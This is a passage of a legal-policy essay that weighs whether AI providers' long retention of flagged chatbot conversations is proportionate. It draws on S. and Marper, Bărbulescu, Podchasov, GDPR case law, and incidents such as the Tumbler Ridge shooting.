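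Some of his readers disagreed. One argued that a very large database will produce chance matches, and that an innocent person whose profile is on it becomes a possible suspect in every unsolved crime. Another replied that a large database might be safer, because police and juries would learn that a match is not conclusive. A third supported the use of DNA but thought the Court was right about the British system, because removal depended on a chief constable's discretion and Scotland managed with different rules.

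Gardner was right that any time limit will eventually lose a match that would have come a week later, and the judges did not try to estimate how often that would happen. Their comparison with other countries showed that Britain was unusual, but did not show that the other countries solved as many crimes. Still, the government had to justify permanent storage, and its best examples fell within two years.

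Sedley proposed a different remedy for the stigma. He would have put the whole population on the database, so that nobody could infer anything about a person from their being on it. OpenAI's 30-day log of API use is a mild version of this. It singles nobody out, but it contains far more innocent conversations than a system that keeps only flagged ones.

### From an acquitted suspect to a flagged user

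The case for applying *S. and Marper* to flagged conversations can be set out in four steps:

1. Storing data about someone's private life needs justification.
2. A state may not treat the data of unconvicted people like those of convicted people.
3. A flagged user is unconvicted.
4. Keeping all flagged data for a long time, without distinguishing between users, is therefore disproportionate.

As before, assume that a state agency holds the data.

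Storing a flagged chat needs justification if the chat concerns the user's private life, as many do. Christakis describes people typing "their symptoms, their debts, their fears and their secrets" into chatbots. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compares chats with three older kinds of communication. People tell a chatbot dangerous thoughts as they might tell a therapist, but no professional duty of confidentiality protects them. A company stores and monitors chats as it does social media posts, though users do not write them for others to read. Chats are private like email, but no human is at the other end. The paper concludes that providers should use chats only to produce answers unless they can justify another use. It presents this as a moral choice, not a description of what users expect.

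The Court scrutinises storage more strictly when the person has not consented, and a provider could argue that its users agreed to monitoring when they accepted the terms. But the volunteers in *S. and Marper* had also consented, and they could still have their samples destroyed on request. Chatbot users can similarly have ordinary chats deleted, but not flagged ones, so the flag alone causes the difference in treatment.

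Lord Steyn's five reasons show how much more a conversation exposes than the material he had in mind.

| Lord Steyn's reason | Fingerprint or DNA profile | Flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Limited purpose | Police may use it only against crime | Anthropic may also use it for safety research and to train its safety models |
| Useless by itself | Needs a print or stain from a crime scene | A reviewer can read it without anything else |
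| Not public | No publication | No publication, though the provider may share it |
| Means nothing to an untrained person | A pattern or a string of numbers | Ordinary language that may include names and illnesses |
| Large benefit | 8,251 later matches with crime scenes | Providers have disclosed little |

A chat has more in common with the cell sample, which the Court considered the most intrusive of the three records. The sample contained information about health and relatives, and the judges worried that future techniques would extract information nobody could yet foresee. A stored chat can also describe a user's health and family, and in two years a better model could infer more from it than a reviewer can today.

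A flag adds an accusation to the stored data. A 1996 Strasbourg decision accepted the storage of fingerprints and photographs because they contained no "subjective appreciations which called for refutation". *S. and Marper* abandoned that lenient view of fingerprints. Classifier scores and reviewers' notes would have failed even the 1996 test, since they are judgments about a user and can be wrong.

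The Court treated the equal treatment of convicted and unconvicted people as one of several faults in a system that also had no time limit, ignored the seriousness of the offence and lacked any independent review. It did not lay down a general ban on equal treatment. A two-year limit on keeping flagged data would avoid the worst of these faults, the lack of a time limit, unless the limit had an open-ended exception.

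Providers also have no convicted users. The closest equivalent is a user banned for a confirmed violation. A state may treat convicted people more strictly because a court has tested the evidence and the accused has had a chance to answer it. A banned user has usually had neither a hearing nor an independent judge, so the provider cannot justify keeping the file on the same grounds.

The presumption of innocence doesn't fully fit a flagged user's situation either, because it protects people who face a criminal charge, and a flagged user normally faces none. No court has acquitted Marta, the thriller writer from the earlier example, so no official could breach the presumption by doubting an acquittal. The stigma is also different, because Marta won't feel that anyone doubts her innocence if she never learns of the flag, though the record can still count against her in a later review.

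The objection to treating cleared people like convicted ones does apply to flagged users. A provider that keeps dismissed flags for as long as confirmed violations ignores the result of its own review, much as the British police ignored S.'s acquittal.

Every user is unconvicted in this sense, so the word doesn't distinguish flagged users from those the provider never flagged. The strength of the suspicion is a more useful comparison, and a flag is much weaker than what S. and Marper faced, since both had been arrested and charged. A flag may come from a classifier without anyone reading the chat. Even for referrals, Cheon and colleagues found that only one of six American companies, OpenAI, stated in its public documents that people make the decision. If the state could not keep S.'s fingerprints indefinitely after a formal charge, it would seem to need even better reasons to keep Marta's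 chat after a flag.

But a court had cleared S., and many flags are never resolved. If nobody reviews a flag, or a reviewer cannot tell what the user meant, the suspicion is weak but still open. Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among the stricter countries in the Court's comparison, allowed police to keep DNA when suspicions about a person remained. *S. and Marper* therefore helps users most when a reviewer has dismissed their flags, and rather less when their flags are unresolved.

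Providers also have different reasons for keeping flagged chats than police have for keeping DNA. After S.'s trial, the police kept his fingerprints in case he later committed a crime, not as evidence of the alleged robbery. A flagged chat may itself be the violation, and the provider needs it to explain a ban, decide an appeal or recognise a later step in a plan the user has already begun. Any misuse also took place on the provider's own service, so the provider has a more direct interest in the record than the police had in an acquitted boy's fingerprints. That supports keeping the chat until the ban and any appeal are settled, but it is a poor reason to keep it after a reviewer has found no violation.

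The fourth step therefore needs narrowing. The judgment counts against a rule that sets the same long storage period for every flag, however serious the flag is and whatever a review finds. It counts more strongly against such a rule if exceptions can extend that period without limit. But it does not make storage disproportionate merely because it lasts two years.

### Four flagged users

Suppose Marta has reached the last chapter of her thriller, in which the fired employee returns to his office and shoots his colleagues. She asks the chatbot how long the attack would last and how the survivors would behave. A classifier flags the scene for mass violence. A reviewer sees forty pages of manuscript above the scene and dismisses the flag.

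Marta is now in much the same position as S., or as Amann once the Swiss authorities understood what he was selling, because someone has examined the suspicion and found nothing to support it. A real attacker might also pretend to be writing a novel, so the reviewer may have been fooled. That possibility might justify a short period in which a second reviewer could correct a mistake, but acquitted defendants are sometimes guilty too, and the Court did not accept this as a reason to keep everyone's data indefinitely. Once that period ends, the provider has little reason to keep the manuscript, though a brief note that a person dismissed the flag would help Marta when she revises the chapter and sets off the classifier again.

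A security researcher is harder to clear. Suppose he tests hospital networks for a living and asks the chatbot to write code that exploits a weakness in one of them. A criminal could send the same request without the hospital's permission, and the chat may contain no proof that the researcher has it. The reviewer leaves the flag open, and the researcher is flagged again the following week.

The Court's list of relevant factors included previous arrests, and a provider might count previous flags in the same way. But this user's flags would mostly reflect how often he works. Britain's database had a related problem, because police arrested some groups more often, which made those groups more likely to be on it. The fact that the chats are about work doesn't help the provider either, because the Court confirmed in *Amann* that private life can include professional activity. The chats may also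 describe weaknesses that the hospital has not yet fixed, which makes them dangerous to store. Keeping the flag open for a limited time is defensible, but asking the researcher for proof of permission would resolve more than storing the chats for another year.

The analogy fits least well when a user describes suicidal thoughts. Cheon and colleagues note that suicide and self-harm are not crimes in most jurisdictions, so a court usually could not convict or acquit the user of anything. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police. The usual reason for keeping police data, to catch offenders, therefore does not apply. The provider might instead keep the data to recognise the user if the crisis returns, or to check whether the chatbot answered well.

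Those are reasonable aims, but they concern the user's own welfare, and the records would contain some of the most sensitive health information a provider can hold. The researchers also cite evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians when they fear coercion. Someone who knew that such a chat would be kept for two years alongside those of would-be attackers might not write it. The stigma argument from *S. and Marper* applies especially strongly here, even though the rest of the judgment does not. If the user is a child, the judges' concern about the effect on young people also applies.

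In March, the last user asks for help with an attack on his former workplace. The chatbot refuses, a reviewer finds the message alarming but vague, and the provider sends a warning. In September he asks again and gives a date. A reviewer who had only the September message could still act on it, but the March message shows that the idea has lasted six months and become more specific.

Nearly all of the Court's factors favour keeping his March chat. The possible harm is grave, a person rather than a classifier has judged the message worrying, and the repetition strengthens the suspicion. He resembles the suspects in the government's four rape cases, where data the police had kept for up to two years proved useful. But a second flag is further evidence only if it adds new information, and Marta could easily ask about the same massacre twice and be flagged both times.

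A provider can sometimes act on a serious message without a long archive. Cheon and colleagues describe a Florida woman who wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026), the arrest report dates the message to 26 September 2026. Automated monitoring flagged it, staff reviewed it, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. This account relies on the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (2026) appeared on 5 October. If the account is accurate, Anthropic acted on a recent message, and a two-year archive would have made little difference to the referral.

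Even a flagged user who is charged may be acquitted. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws on threats apply only if the threat reaches another person, or if another person could at least see it, so it is uncertain whether words written only to a chatbot would qualify. Someone acquitted on that ground is legally in the same position as S. The provider might still have the conversation, the score and the reviewer's note, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published retention rules for flagged data mention acquittal.

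## Whether human-rights case law applies to a private company

A company, not a state agency, holds Marta's conversation. The company can correctly reply that the judges in *S. and Marper* were ruling on Britain's obligations.

### The company's case

The Convention binds only states, so Marta could bring a case in Strasbourg against a state, but not against Anthropic or OpenAI. The difference matters because a state can imprison people and nobody can opt out of its policing, while a chatbot company can close an account or call the police but cannot arrest anyone. Marta also accepted the company's terms, which mentioned monitoring, and she can stop using the service. The record concerns the company's own service, and a shopkeeper may likewise remember who stole from the shop without holding a trial, even if a court acquits the person.

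German judges have accepted much of this. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) concerns a 16-year-old Bayern Munich supporter who went to an away match in Duisburg in 2006. Fans fought afterwards, and police detained about 50 people, including him. Prosecutors investigated him for rioting, and the Duisburg club banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. Prosecutors dropped the case because any guilt was minor, but the club kept the ban in place without hearing him. His name was on a national list that the football association regularly sent to clubs, which passed information from it to the police.

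The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the banned man, holding that a stadium operator does not have to prove a crime as long as specific facts support its concern about future trouble. According to the court's *Decision in “Stadium Ban” proceedings clarifies the indirect horizontal effects* (2018), he had knowingly associated with a violent group, and this remained true after the investigation ended. An AI provider could make the same argument about a user it has banned.

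Companies may even share data about customers they do not suspect. PPC Land's *German court permits telecoms to share customer data with Schufa for fraud* reports a November 2025 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A phone company had given SCHUFA, a private credit agency, its customers' names, addresses and notices of new or ended contracts without asking them. A consumer association tried and failed to have the practice banned.

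Only a state can breach Article 8, so a provider does not breach it by keeping a flagged chat for two years. But courts and legislators have held companies to similar standards in other ways, some much more binding than others.

### An employer who read the messages

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerns a sales engineer at a private company in Bucharest. Bogdan Bărbulescu had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company's rules prohibited personal use of its computers but did not mention that anyone might read employees' messages. The company recorded his messages from 5 to 13 July 2007. When he insisted that he had used the account only for work, it produced a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him a few weeks later.

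The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and in 2016 a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The Grand Chamber found a violation by eleven votes to six, according to the court's press release, *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017).

The majority accepted that the state had not interfered, because a private firm had read the messages. But states also have "positive obligations", duties to protect people's rights against others. Romania's courts therefore should have balanced the employee's privacy against the employer's interest in running its business, and they had not done so properly. The Court listed six matters that national courts should examine in such cases.

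| Matter to examine | Bărbulescu's messages | A flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | He apparently did not know that the company might read the content | Terms mention monitoring, but users may never learn of a flag |
| Extent | The company recorded everything he sent on the account for nine days | Software scans chats widely, and people read some of the flagged ones |
| Reasons | Only theoretical risks | A particular message, unless a reviewer has cleared it |
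| Milder methods | The Romanian courts barely considered any | Perhaps a short note instead of the whole chat |
| Consequences | Dismissal | Nothing, a warning, a ban or, rarely, a referral |
| Safeguards | Nobody established when the company first read the messages | Some providers log or restrict staff access |

The reasons for the monitoring matter most for retention. A Romanian court had cited the risks of damage to computer systems, liability for illegal activity online and leaks of trade secrets. The Strasbourg judges dismissed these risks as theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. A provider with an unresolved flag can at least point to something the user wrote. Once a reviewer has cleared Marta, the risk she poses is about as theoretical as those in Bărbulescu's case.

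The judgment binds Romania. The employer was not a party, and Bărbulescu won no damages. The judgment can still affect a provider through the national courts. If Marta sued a provider in a member state, she could ask the judge to apply the Court's criteria, and if the judge ignored them, she could complain about that state in Strasbourg. The outcome would be uncertain, because states have wide discretion in this area and the Court relied partly on the employee's legal subordination to the employer, which a chatbot user doesn't share. On the other hand, Bărbulescu's employer had banned private conversations, whereas chatbot companies invite them. The case was also about reading messages, and the judges did not rule on how long the employer could keep the transcript.

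Marta has a more practical problem, which is that she may never find out she was monitored. Bărbulescu knew because his employer handed him the transcript. *AI and the Inner Sphere*, a master's thesis that applies the case to AI, argues that judges weighing proportionality tend to look for visible, immediate harm and may overlook gradual effects such as self-censorship (Soyol-Erdene, 2026). Secret retention is a good example, because a user who stops asking about her medication for fear that somebody might keep the answer has no evidence as concrete as a dismissal letter to show a judge.

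### When the law makes a company keep messages

Since 2016, Russian law has required messaging services to store the content of all messages for six months and related data, such as who contacted whom, for a year. They must also give the security services access and help them decrypt messages. Anton Podchasov, who used one of these services, Telegram, challenged the law in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). The European Court of Human Rights held that storing his messages interfered with his right to respect for private life, even though he had no evidence that any official had looked at them. Although a private company stored the messages, the court held Russia responsible because its law required the storage.

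The judges were "struck by the extremely broad duty of retention", which covered every user, including those under no suspicion. The security services could also access the stored messages directly, without showing the company a court order, and the duty to decrypt threatened to weaken encryption for everyone. The judges held that the legislation as a whole was not necessary in a democratic society. They did not decide whether six months would have been acceptable under a narrower law with better safeguards.

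When a state requires a company to store user data, the storage must meet the full Article 8 test, and a user can challenge the law without showing that anyone has opened a file. This is the strongest basis for applying the Convention to data a company holds. Russia had already left the Convention system by the time of the judgment, but the European Audiovisual Observatory considers the judgment highly relevant to all the remaining states.

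It doesn't cover Anthropic's two-year period, because Anthropic chose that period itself. If a European parliament responded to an attack by requiring chatbot companies to keep every flagged conversation for two years, the law would be narrower than Russia's, since each record would begin with some sign of danger. But a classifier's flag is a much weaker sign than the "reasonable suspicion" the judges mentioned, and the law would require companies to keep content four times as long as Russia's did. The parliament would also have to set out who could see the chats and how companies must destroy them, which providers now decide for themselves.

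Marta could challenge such a law directly at the European Court of Human Rights, but if companies voluntarily kept the same conversations for the same two years, she would have to rely on the weaker argument from *Bărbulescu*. A government that wanted the conversations kept might therefore prefer to encourage companies to keep them instead of requiring it, to avoid litigation.

### What the GDPR requires of the company itself

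The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, binds companies directly. It covers American providers that offer services to people in the EU, and users can complain to a regulator or sue. Regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the regulation's basic principles.

Article 5 contains those principles. A company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Under the storage limitation rule, it may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The company must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the provider would have to show why it needs two years, without Marta first having to prove that this is too long.

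Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal ground for all processing. For records of misuse, the obvious ground is "legitimate interests", for which the Court of Justice in Luxembourg sets three conditions. The company or a third party must have a legitimate interest. The processing must be strictly necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. The interests and rights of the person concerned must not outweigh the legitimate interest. This test is close to the Strasbourg proportionality test, but it applies to the company itself.

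A provider would easily meet the first condition, since preventing violence and protecting its service are legitimate aims. The other two are harder to meet after a reviewer has dismissed a flag, because a brief note of the dismissal may be as useful to the provider as the whole chat. The judges also consider what people can reasonably expect. Users who have read the terms may expect monitoring, but few would guess that a provider might keep a score for seven years.

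### The credit agency that kept its copy too long

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to a retention period in *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (2023). A court had released two Germans from their remaining debts after insolvency. Germany's public insolvency register shows such a release for six months. The credit agency SCHUFA copied the information into its own database and kept it for three years, as an industry code of conduct allowed. The two asked Hesse's data-protection commissioner to order deletion, but the commissioner refused.

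SCHUFA argued that lenders need to know whom they can trust, and the judges agreed that this was a legitimate interest. But lenders treat a release from debt as a bad sign, even though its purpose is to let people return to economic life. The judges held that the longer an agency stores the information, the greater the effect on the person and the stricter the conditions for storing it. The German legislature had set a six-month limit for the public register, deciding that the debtor's interests should prevail after that. SCHUFA therefore could not rely on legitimate interests to keep its copy beyond six months and had to delete it. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold a copy even during the six months.

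A regulator's approval did not make the industry code lawful, because a code cannot permit what Article 6 forbids. Likewise, if the large AI companies agreed on a standard retention period for flagged chats, their agreement would not make the period lawful.

The ruling is less helpful on how long the period should be, because no public register of flagged users exists and no legislature has set a period from which a court could infer when a user's interests prevail. Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied on a similar distinction in December 2025, in a case about a man who had paid his debts late. heise online's *Credit data storage* explains that SCHUFA had learned of the debts from the creditors themselves, so the judges did not apply the rule against keeping data longer than a public register does. According to Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management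 with landmark data retention* (2026), credit agencies may keep such data for up to three years after the person settles the debt, or 18 months in narrow circumstances where the person's risk has demonstrably stabilised.

Flagged chats are more like the late payments than the insolvency data, because the provider collects them itself. Suppose a provider refers a user to the police, a court acquits him and the police delete their file. He could argue that the provider's copy defeats the purpose of that deletion, as SCHUFA's copy of the insolvency data did. The provider would reply that it had the conversation before the police did and copied nothing from them.

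A three-year period for records of unpaid bills doesn't justify two years for flags, because a creditor can document an unpaid bill, while a flag is often an opinion about what someone meant. The 18-month exception is more relevant to flagged users. It shortens storage for people who have given no further cause for concern, and Anthropic's published rule has no similar exception.

### When a flag accuses someone of a crime

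Article 10 of the GDPR is stricter than Article 6 because a legitimate interest is not enough by itself to justify processing data relating to criminal convictions and offences. Companies may process this data only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.

It is hard to decide which flags fall under this rule. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and *What is criminal offence data?*, guidance from the ICO, its data-protection regulator, interprets criminal offence data broadly enough to include suspicions and allegations. The ICO's *Criminal offence data* adds that a company without official authority must meet a specific condition in British legislation to process such data, although the regulator is revising this guidance after a change in the law. EU regulators and courts need not follow the British interpretation.

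If human-rights case law did apply to a private company, much would depend on what each user was flagged for. A label for child sexual abuse material is plainly an accusation of an offence, while a record that someone opened an account in an unsupported country is not. Marta's score is somewhere in between, because writing about a massacre is legal but a category called "attack planning" would suggest that she was preparing one. A more serious suspicion gives providers a better reason to keep the record, but also makes it more likely that they need a law authorising them to keep it.

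National laws on this differ, and some have been very strict. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, says Swedish companies often needed the regulator's permission to check names against international sanctions lists, because those lists may mention offences. Sharing records adds to the risk. The ICO gives the example of a company that breaches Article 10 by listing people in its industry who have criminal convictions and offering the list to other employers. AI providers that wanted to exchange lists of users banned for suspected crimes would have to consider that example, even though those users have no convictions.

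### The UN principles and companies' own promises

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to all companies but are not legally binding. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights even where national law requires less, and victims should have access to a remedy.

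Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, includes AI companies among the businesses the UN principles cover, but argues that many of them rely instead on their own ethics or safety frameworks, which are voluntary and inconsistent. A provider that followed the UN principles would study how its retention periods affect the people it flags, including those it flags by mistake, and would give them a way to complain. If it did neither, no court would fine it for breaching the principles, but critics could cite them against it, as Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) does over the scraping of personal data from the web to train chatbots.

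Microsoft has publicly committed to the Guiding Principles. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when it wrote the first set of principles for training Claude, but those principles governed the model's answers, not the company's records. A promise about retention is more useful to Marta than a general statement about rights, because she can check whether the company has kept it. Regulators may also be able to enforce it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about how it handles their data.

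### Private searches in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, but in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) the Supreme Court held that it restricts only the government. A provider therefore does not breach the amendment if it scans a chat on its own initiative, keeps it for two years and gives it to the police. American constitutional law also has no general equivalent of the duty that Romania failed to meet in Bărbulescu's case. Limits on companies come mainly from ordinary legislation. California's privacy law, for example, forbids the businesses it covers from keeping personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they have disclosed.

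Government involvement can make a private search subject to the Fourth Amendment even when no law requires the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test staff for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed them to do so in some other situations. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to the optional tests as well, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the tests done and the results shared. It then upheld the tests as reasonable. By the same reasoning, the Fourth Amendment might cover AI companies' archives of flagged chats if officials shielded the companies from lawsuits over storing them and made clear that they wanted access, though a general appeal for safer chatbots probably would not be enough.

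US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but not to look for it, and American courts have generally treated their scanning as a private search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of a user's files to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that his search went further than Google's and therefore breached the Fourth Amendment, though other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. A police officer would likewise be the first person to review a flagged chat if the provider had examined it only with a classifier before reporting it.

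### Does accepting the terms settle the matter?

Bărbulescu had signed a copy of his employer's rules. The European Court of Human Rights questioned how much privacy he could still expect, but held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". That reasoning may apply less strongly to Marta, because he needed his job and she can write a thriller without a chatbot.

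The German stadium case suggests that constitutional duties can apply to a private company even if its service is not a necessity. The constitutional court placed duties on football clubs because they admitted the general public and because a nationwide ban seriously limited a person's social life. It added that a monopoly or a structural advantage might have the same effect. The clubs therefore needed factual reasons for a ban, in principle had to hear the person, normally beforehand, and had to give reasons on request. A large chatbot company also admits nearly everyone, and losing access could harm some people more than missing football matches. But the clubs' duties concerned exclusion, so they would help a banned user more than Marta, who still has her account and is complaining about storage.

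Marta could look for another provider, but all five providers in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read chats. She could run a freely available model on her own computer, where no company would see her questions, if she had the equipment and could accept a weaker model. Providers offer zero data retention mainly to business customers. An employee whose firm requires her to use Claude has even less choice and is in much the same position as Bărbulescu.

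When all the main services monitor their users, accepting the terms is weak evidence that a user doesn't mind. The monitoring may still be justified. Every airline screens its passengers, and most people would defend that because it prevents attacks, not because passengers agreed to it. A provider can defend its flags in the same way, but then it has to show that it needs to keep them, which it was trying to avoid by appealing to the terms.

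The terms can cover only what they disclose. Marta may have agreed to a two-year period for chats that break the rules, but she did not clearly agree to one for a chat that a reviewer has cleared. Her boss, whom she named in the chat, has agreed to nothing. If the provider keeps the chat for two years, it also keeps his name and her account of him.

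## What longer retention helps to detect, and how many flags are wrong

A provider that has to justify keeping flagged chats needs to show how much harm it can prevent with the old records that it could not prevent without them. The number of dangerous people in its files proves little, because the provider might have caught all of them on the day they wrote. The judges in *S. and Marper* reasoned in much the same way when they discounted matches that police could have made at the time of the arrest.

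How much longer retention helps depends on when the provider would otherwise delete the record. Deletion would hide any pattern that takes longer to appear than the record is kept, so deleting after 30 days would hide fewer patterns than deleting after one day, and deleting after two years would hide only the slowest. To justify keeping records for two years rather than 30 days, a provider needs evidence about what it finds between day 30 and the end of the second year, not just evidence that some storage is useful.

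Consumer chats normally stay in the user's account until the user deletes them, so a provider can often look back several months without a special retention rule for flagged data. Such a rule matters mainly when the user has deleted the chat.

### Misuse spread over many sessions

The best evidence for keeping data at all comes from organised misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks consist of many requests and become visible only when a system examines those requests together. It cites state-sponsored espionage and data theft for extortion, two kinds of operation that the company had described in 2025.

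Misuse can also be spread over several accounts. When it announced its new safeguards for businesses, Anthropic reported cases of stolen or misappropriated customer login credentials. Each request from a thief may look ordinary, so the system can detect a change only by comparing requests with the account owner's usual behavior. OpenAI similarly argues, about violence, that a message that seems harmless by itself can be worrying as part of a longer pattern.

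OpenAI's investigations often concern groups of accounts. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises an OpenAI threat report that described a cluster of accounts running a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. OpenAI estimated that the scheme defrauded hundreds of people a month. Other accounts posed as law firms and targeted people who had already lost money to fraud.

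These cases are a good argument against deleting everything on day 1, but they don't show how long a provider needs to keep data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic defends storage for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing for 30 days in particular. The most useful figure would be the time between the first suspicious request and the request that exposed the operation. Anthropic doesn't give that figure in either explanation of the 30-day rule.

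The 30-day rule also has a different purpose from the two-year one. A provider has to search everyone's recent data to discover unnoticed misuse, but it needs only the flagged data to follow up a flag, though perhaps for longer. For the business customers who lost zero data retention, Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep them. It can keep a consumer's flagged chat for two years without any investigation. Businesses are easier to identify and often have their own security staff, which may explain some of the difference. But if Anthropic can open an investigation whenever it needs to keep a business customer's data longer, it could presumably do the same for consumers.

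### Threats that developed over two months

Some people reveal a plan gradually. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *USA Today* report, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who in March 2026 began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages soon became threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. An officer who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

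Police arrested the man that month. The woman had saved many of the harassing messages he sent her directly, so the case did not depend on the chats alone. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies. Under the plea agreement, the court withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave him eight years' probation, so even he has no felony conviction.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a similar case in Brazil. A 36-year-old farmer was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

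In both cases the early messages probably helped investigators tell a plan from an outburst, and a strict 30-day limit could have removed half of them. But neither account mentions the user deleting anything, so the ordinary chat history may have been enough. The cases support keeping messages for two or three months more strongly than keeping them for two years.

These cases also show that the records can be incomplete. The Florida police received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian lawyer says his client's file lacks them too. Without the replies, even a record kept for two years can mislead, because readers can't easily tell whether the user introduced an idea, answered a suggestion, or was continuing a story with ChatGPT. It isn't clear whether OpenAI still had the replies and left them out.

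The best reason to keep some flagged data for a year or more is to recognise a group that comes back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) refers to a network of investment scammers that the company had already reported in 2025. Investigators could use the old case to recognise the same people under new names. They would need account identifiers, a description of how the group works and perhaps a few sample messages, but rarely every chat.

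### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days, the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations on a first ChatGPT account included scenarios involving gun violence. Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief addressed to two Canadian ministers, that OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations multiple times. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police.

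The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) first reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the police, but the leaders decided that the case did not meet the company's standard for doing so. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* points out that Canadian law did not clearly require an AI company to report such a user.

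After the ban, the user kept talking to ChatGPT through the second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack. On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed two family members at home and then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, before dying by suicide. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack.

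Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary described the revised referral criteria to the Canadian government. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI may judge a risk to be imminent, and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds the automated systems use to detect possible violence.

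People still dispute how OpenAI made the original decision. In thirty complaints filed in September, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that officials responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

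### What better retention could have changed

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the outcome depended on OpenAI's referral threshold and how the company's leaders applied it. Staff had the messages in front of them when they made the decision in June 2025, so neither a rule requiring deletion on day 30 nor a ten-year archive would have made it easier or harder. The case is therefore not proof that providers should keep flagged chats for longer.

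It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police already knew the attacker, having visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI would have given them new information, but nobody can know what they would have done with it.

The second account is a better argument for retention, since a provider needs stored data to recognise a banned user who returns. OpenAI already had a system for this, and it failed. As a remedy, O'Leary offered better detection and did not mention longer storage. Even if OpenAI lacked the data it needed, it was probably missing identifiers rather than months of conversation.

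The old messages might have mattered if OpenAI had flagged the second account, because a reviewer who saw both sets of messages could have recognised that the interest in violence had persisted after a ban. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes extensive activity in the second account, but the journalist who reviewed much of it could not get OpenAI to say whether its systems had ever flagged it. If they had not, no reviewer would have had a reason to open the June file.

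The most convincing way retention could have helped is by letting OpenAI review old cases under its new criteria. O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which would have been before the attack. As the criteria changed, the company could have applied them to people it had recently banned for violence, if it still had their conversations. The June file was at most eight months old by then, and OpenAI later concluded that it met the new standard. O'Leary's letter does not mention any such review.

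That is a benefit of keeping a record well beyond 30 days, but it applies only to the few users whose messages a person had read, found alarming and judged to be just below the threshold. It gives a provider little reason to keep a flag that nobody has read, or one like Marta's that a reviewer has dismissed.

After the attack, the stored chats helped investigators reconstruct what had happened, and the attacker's logs later became the subject of litigation. Both uses are legitimate, but they come too late to prevent violence. A provider that cites them to justify storage has to defend it as a way of preserving evidence.

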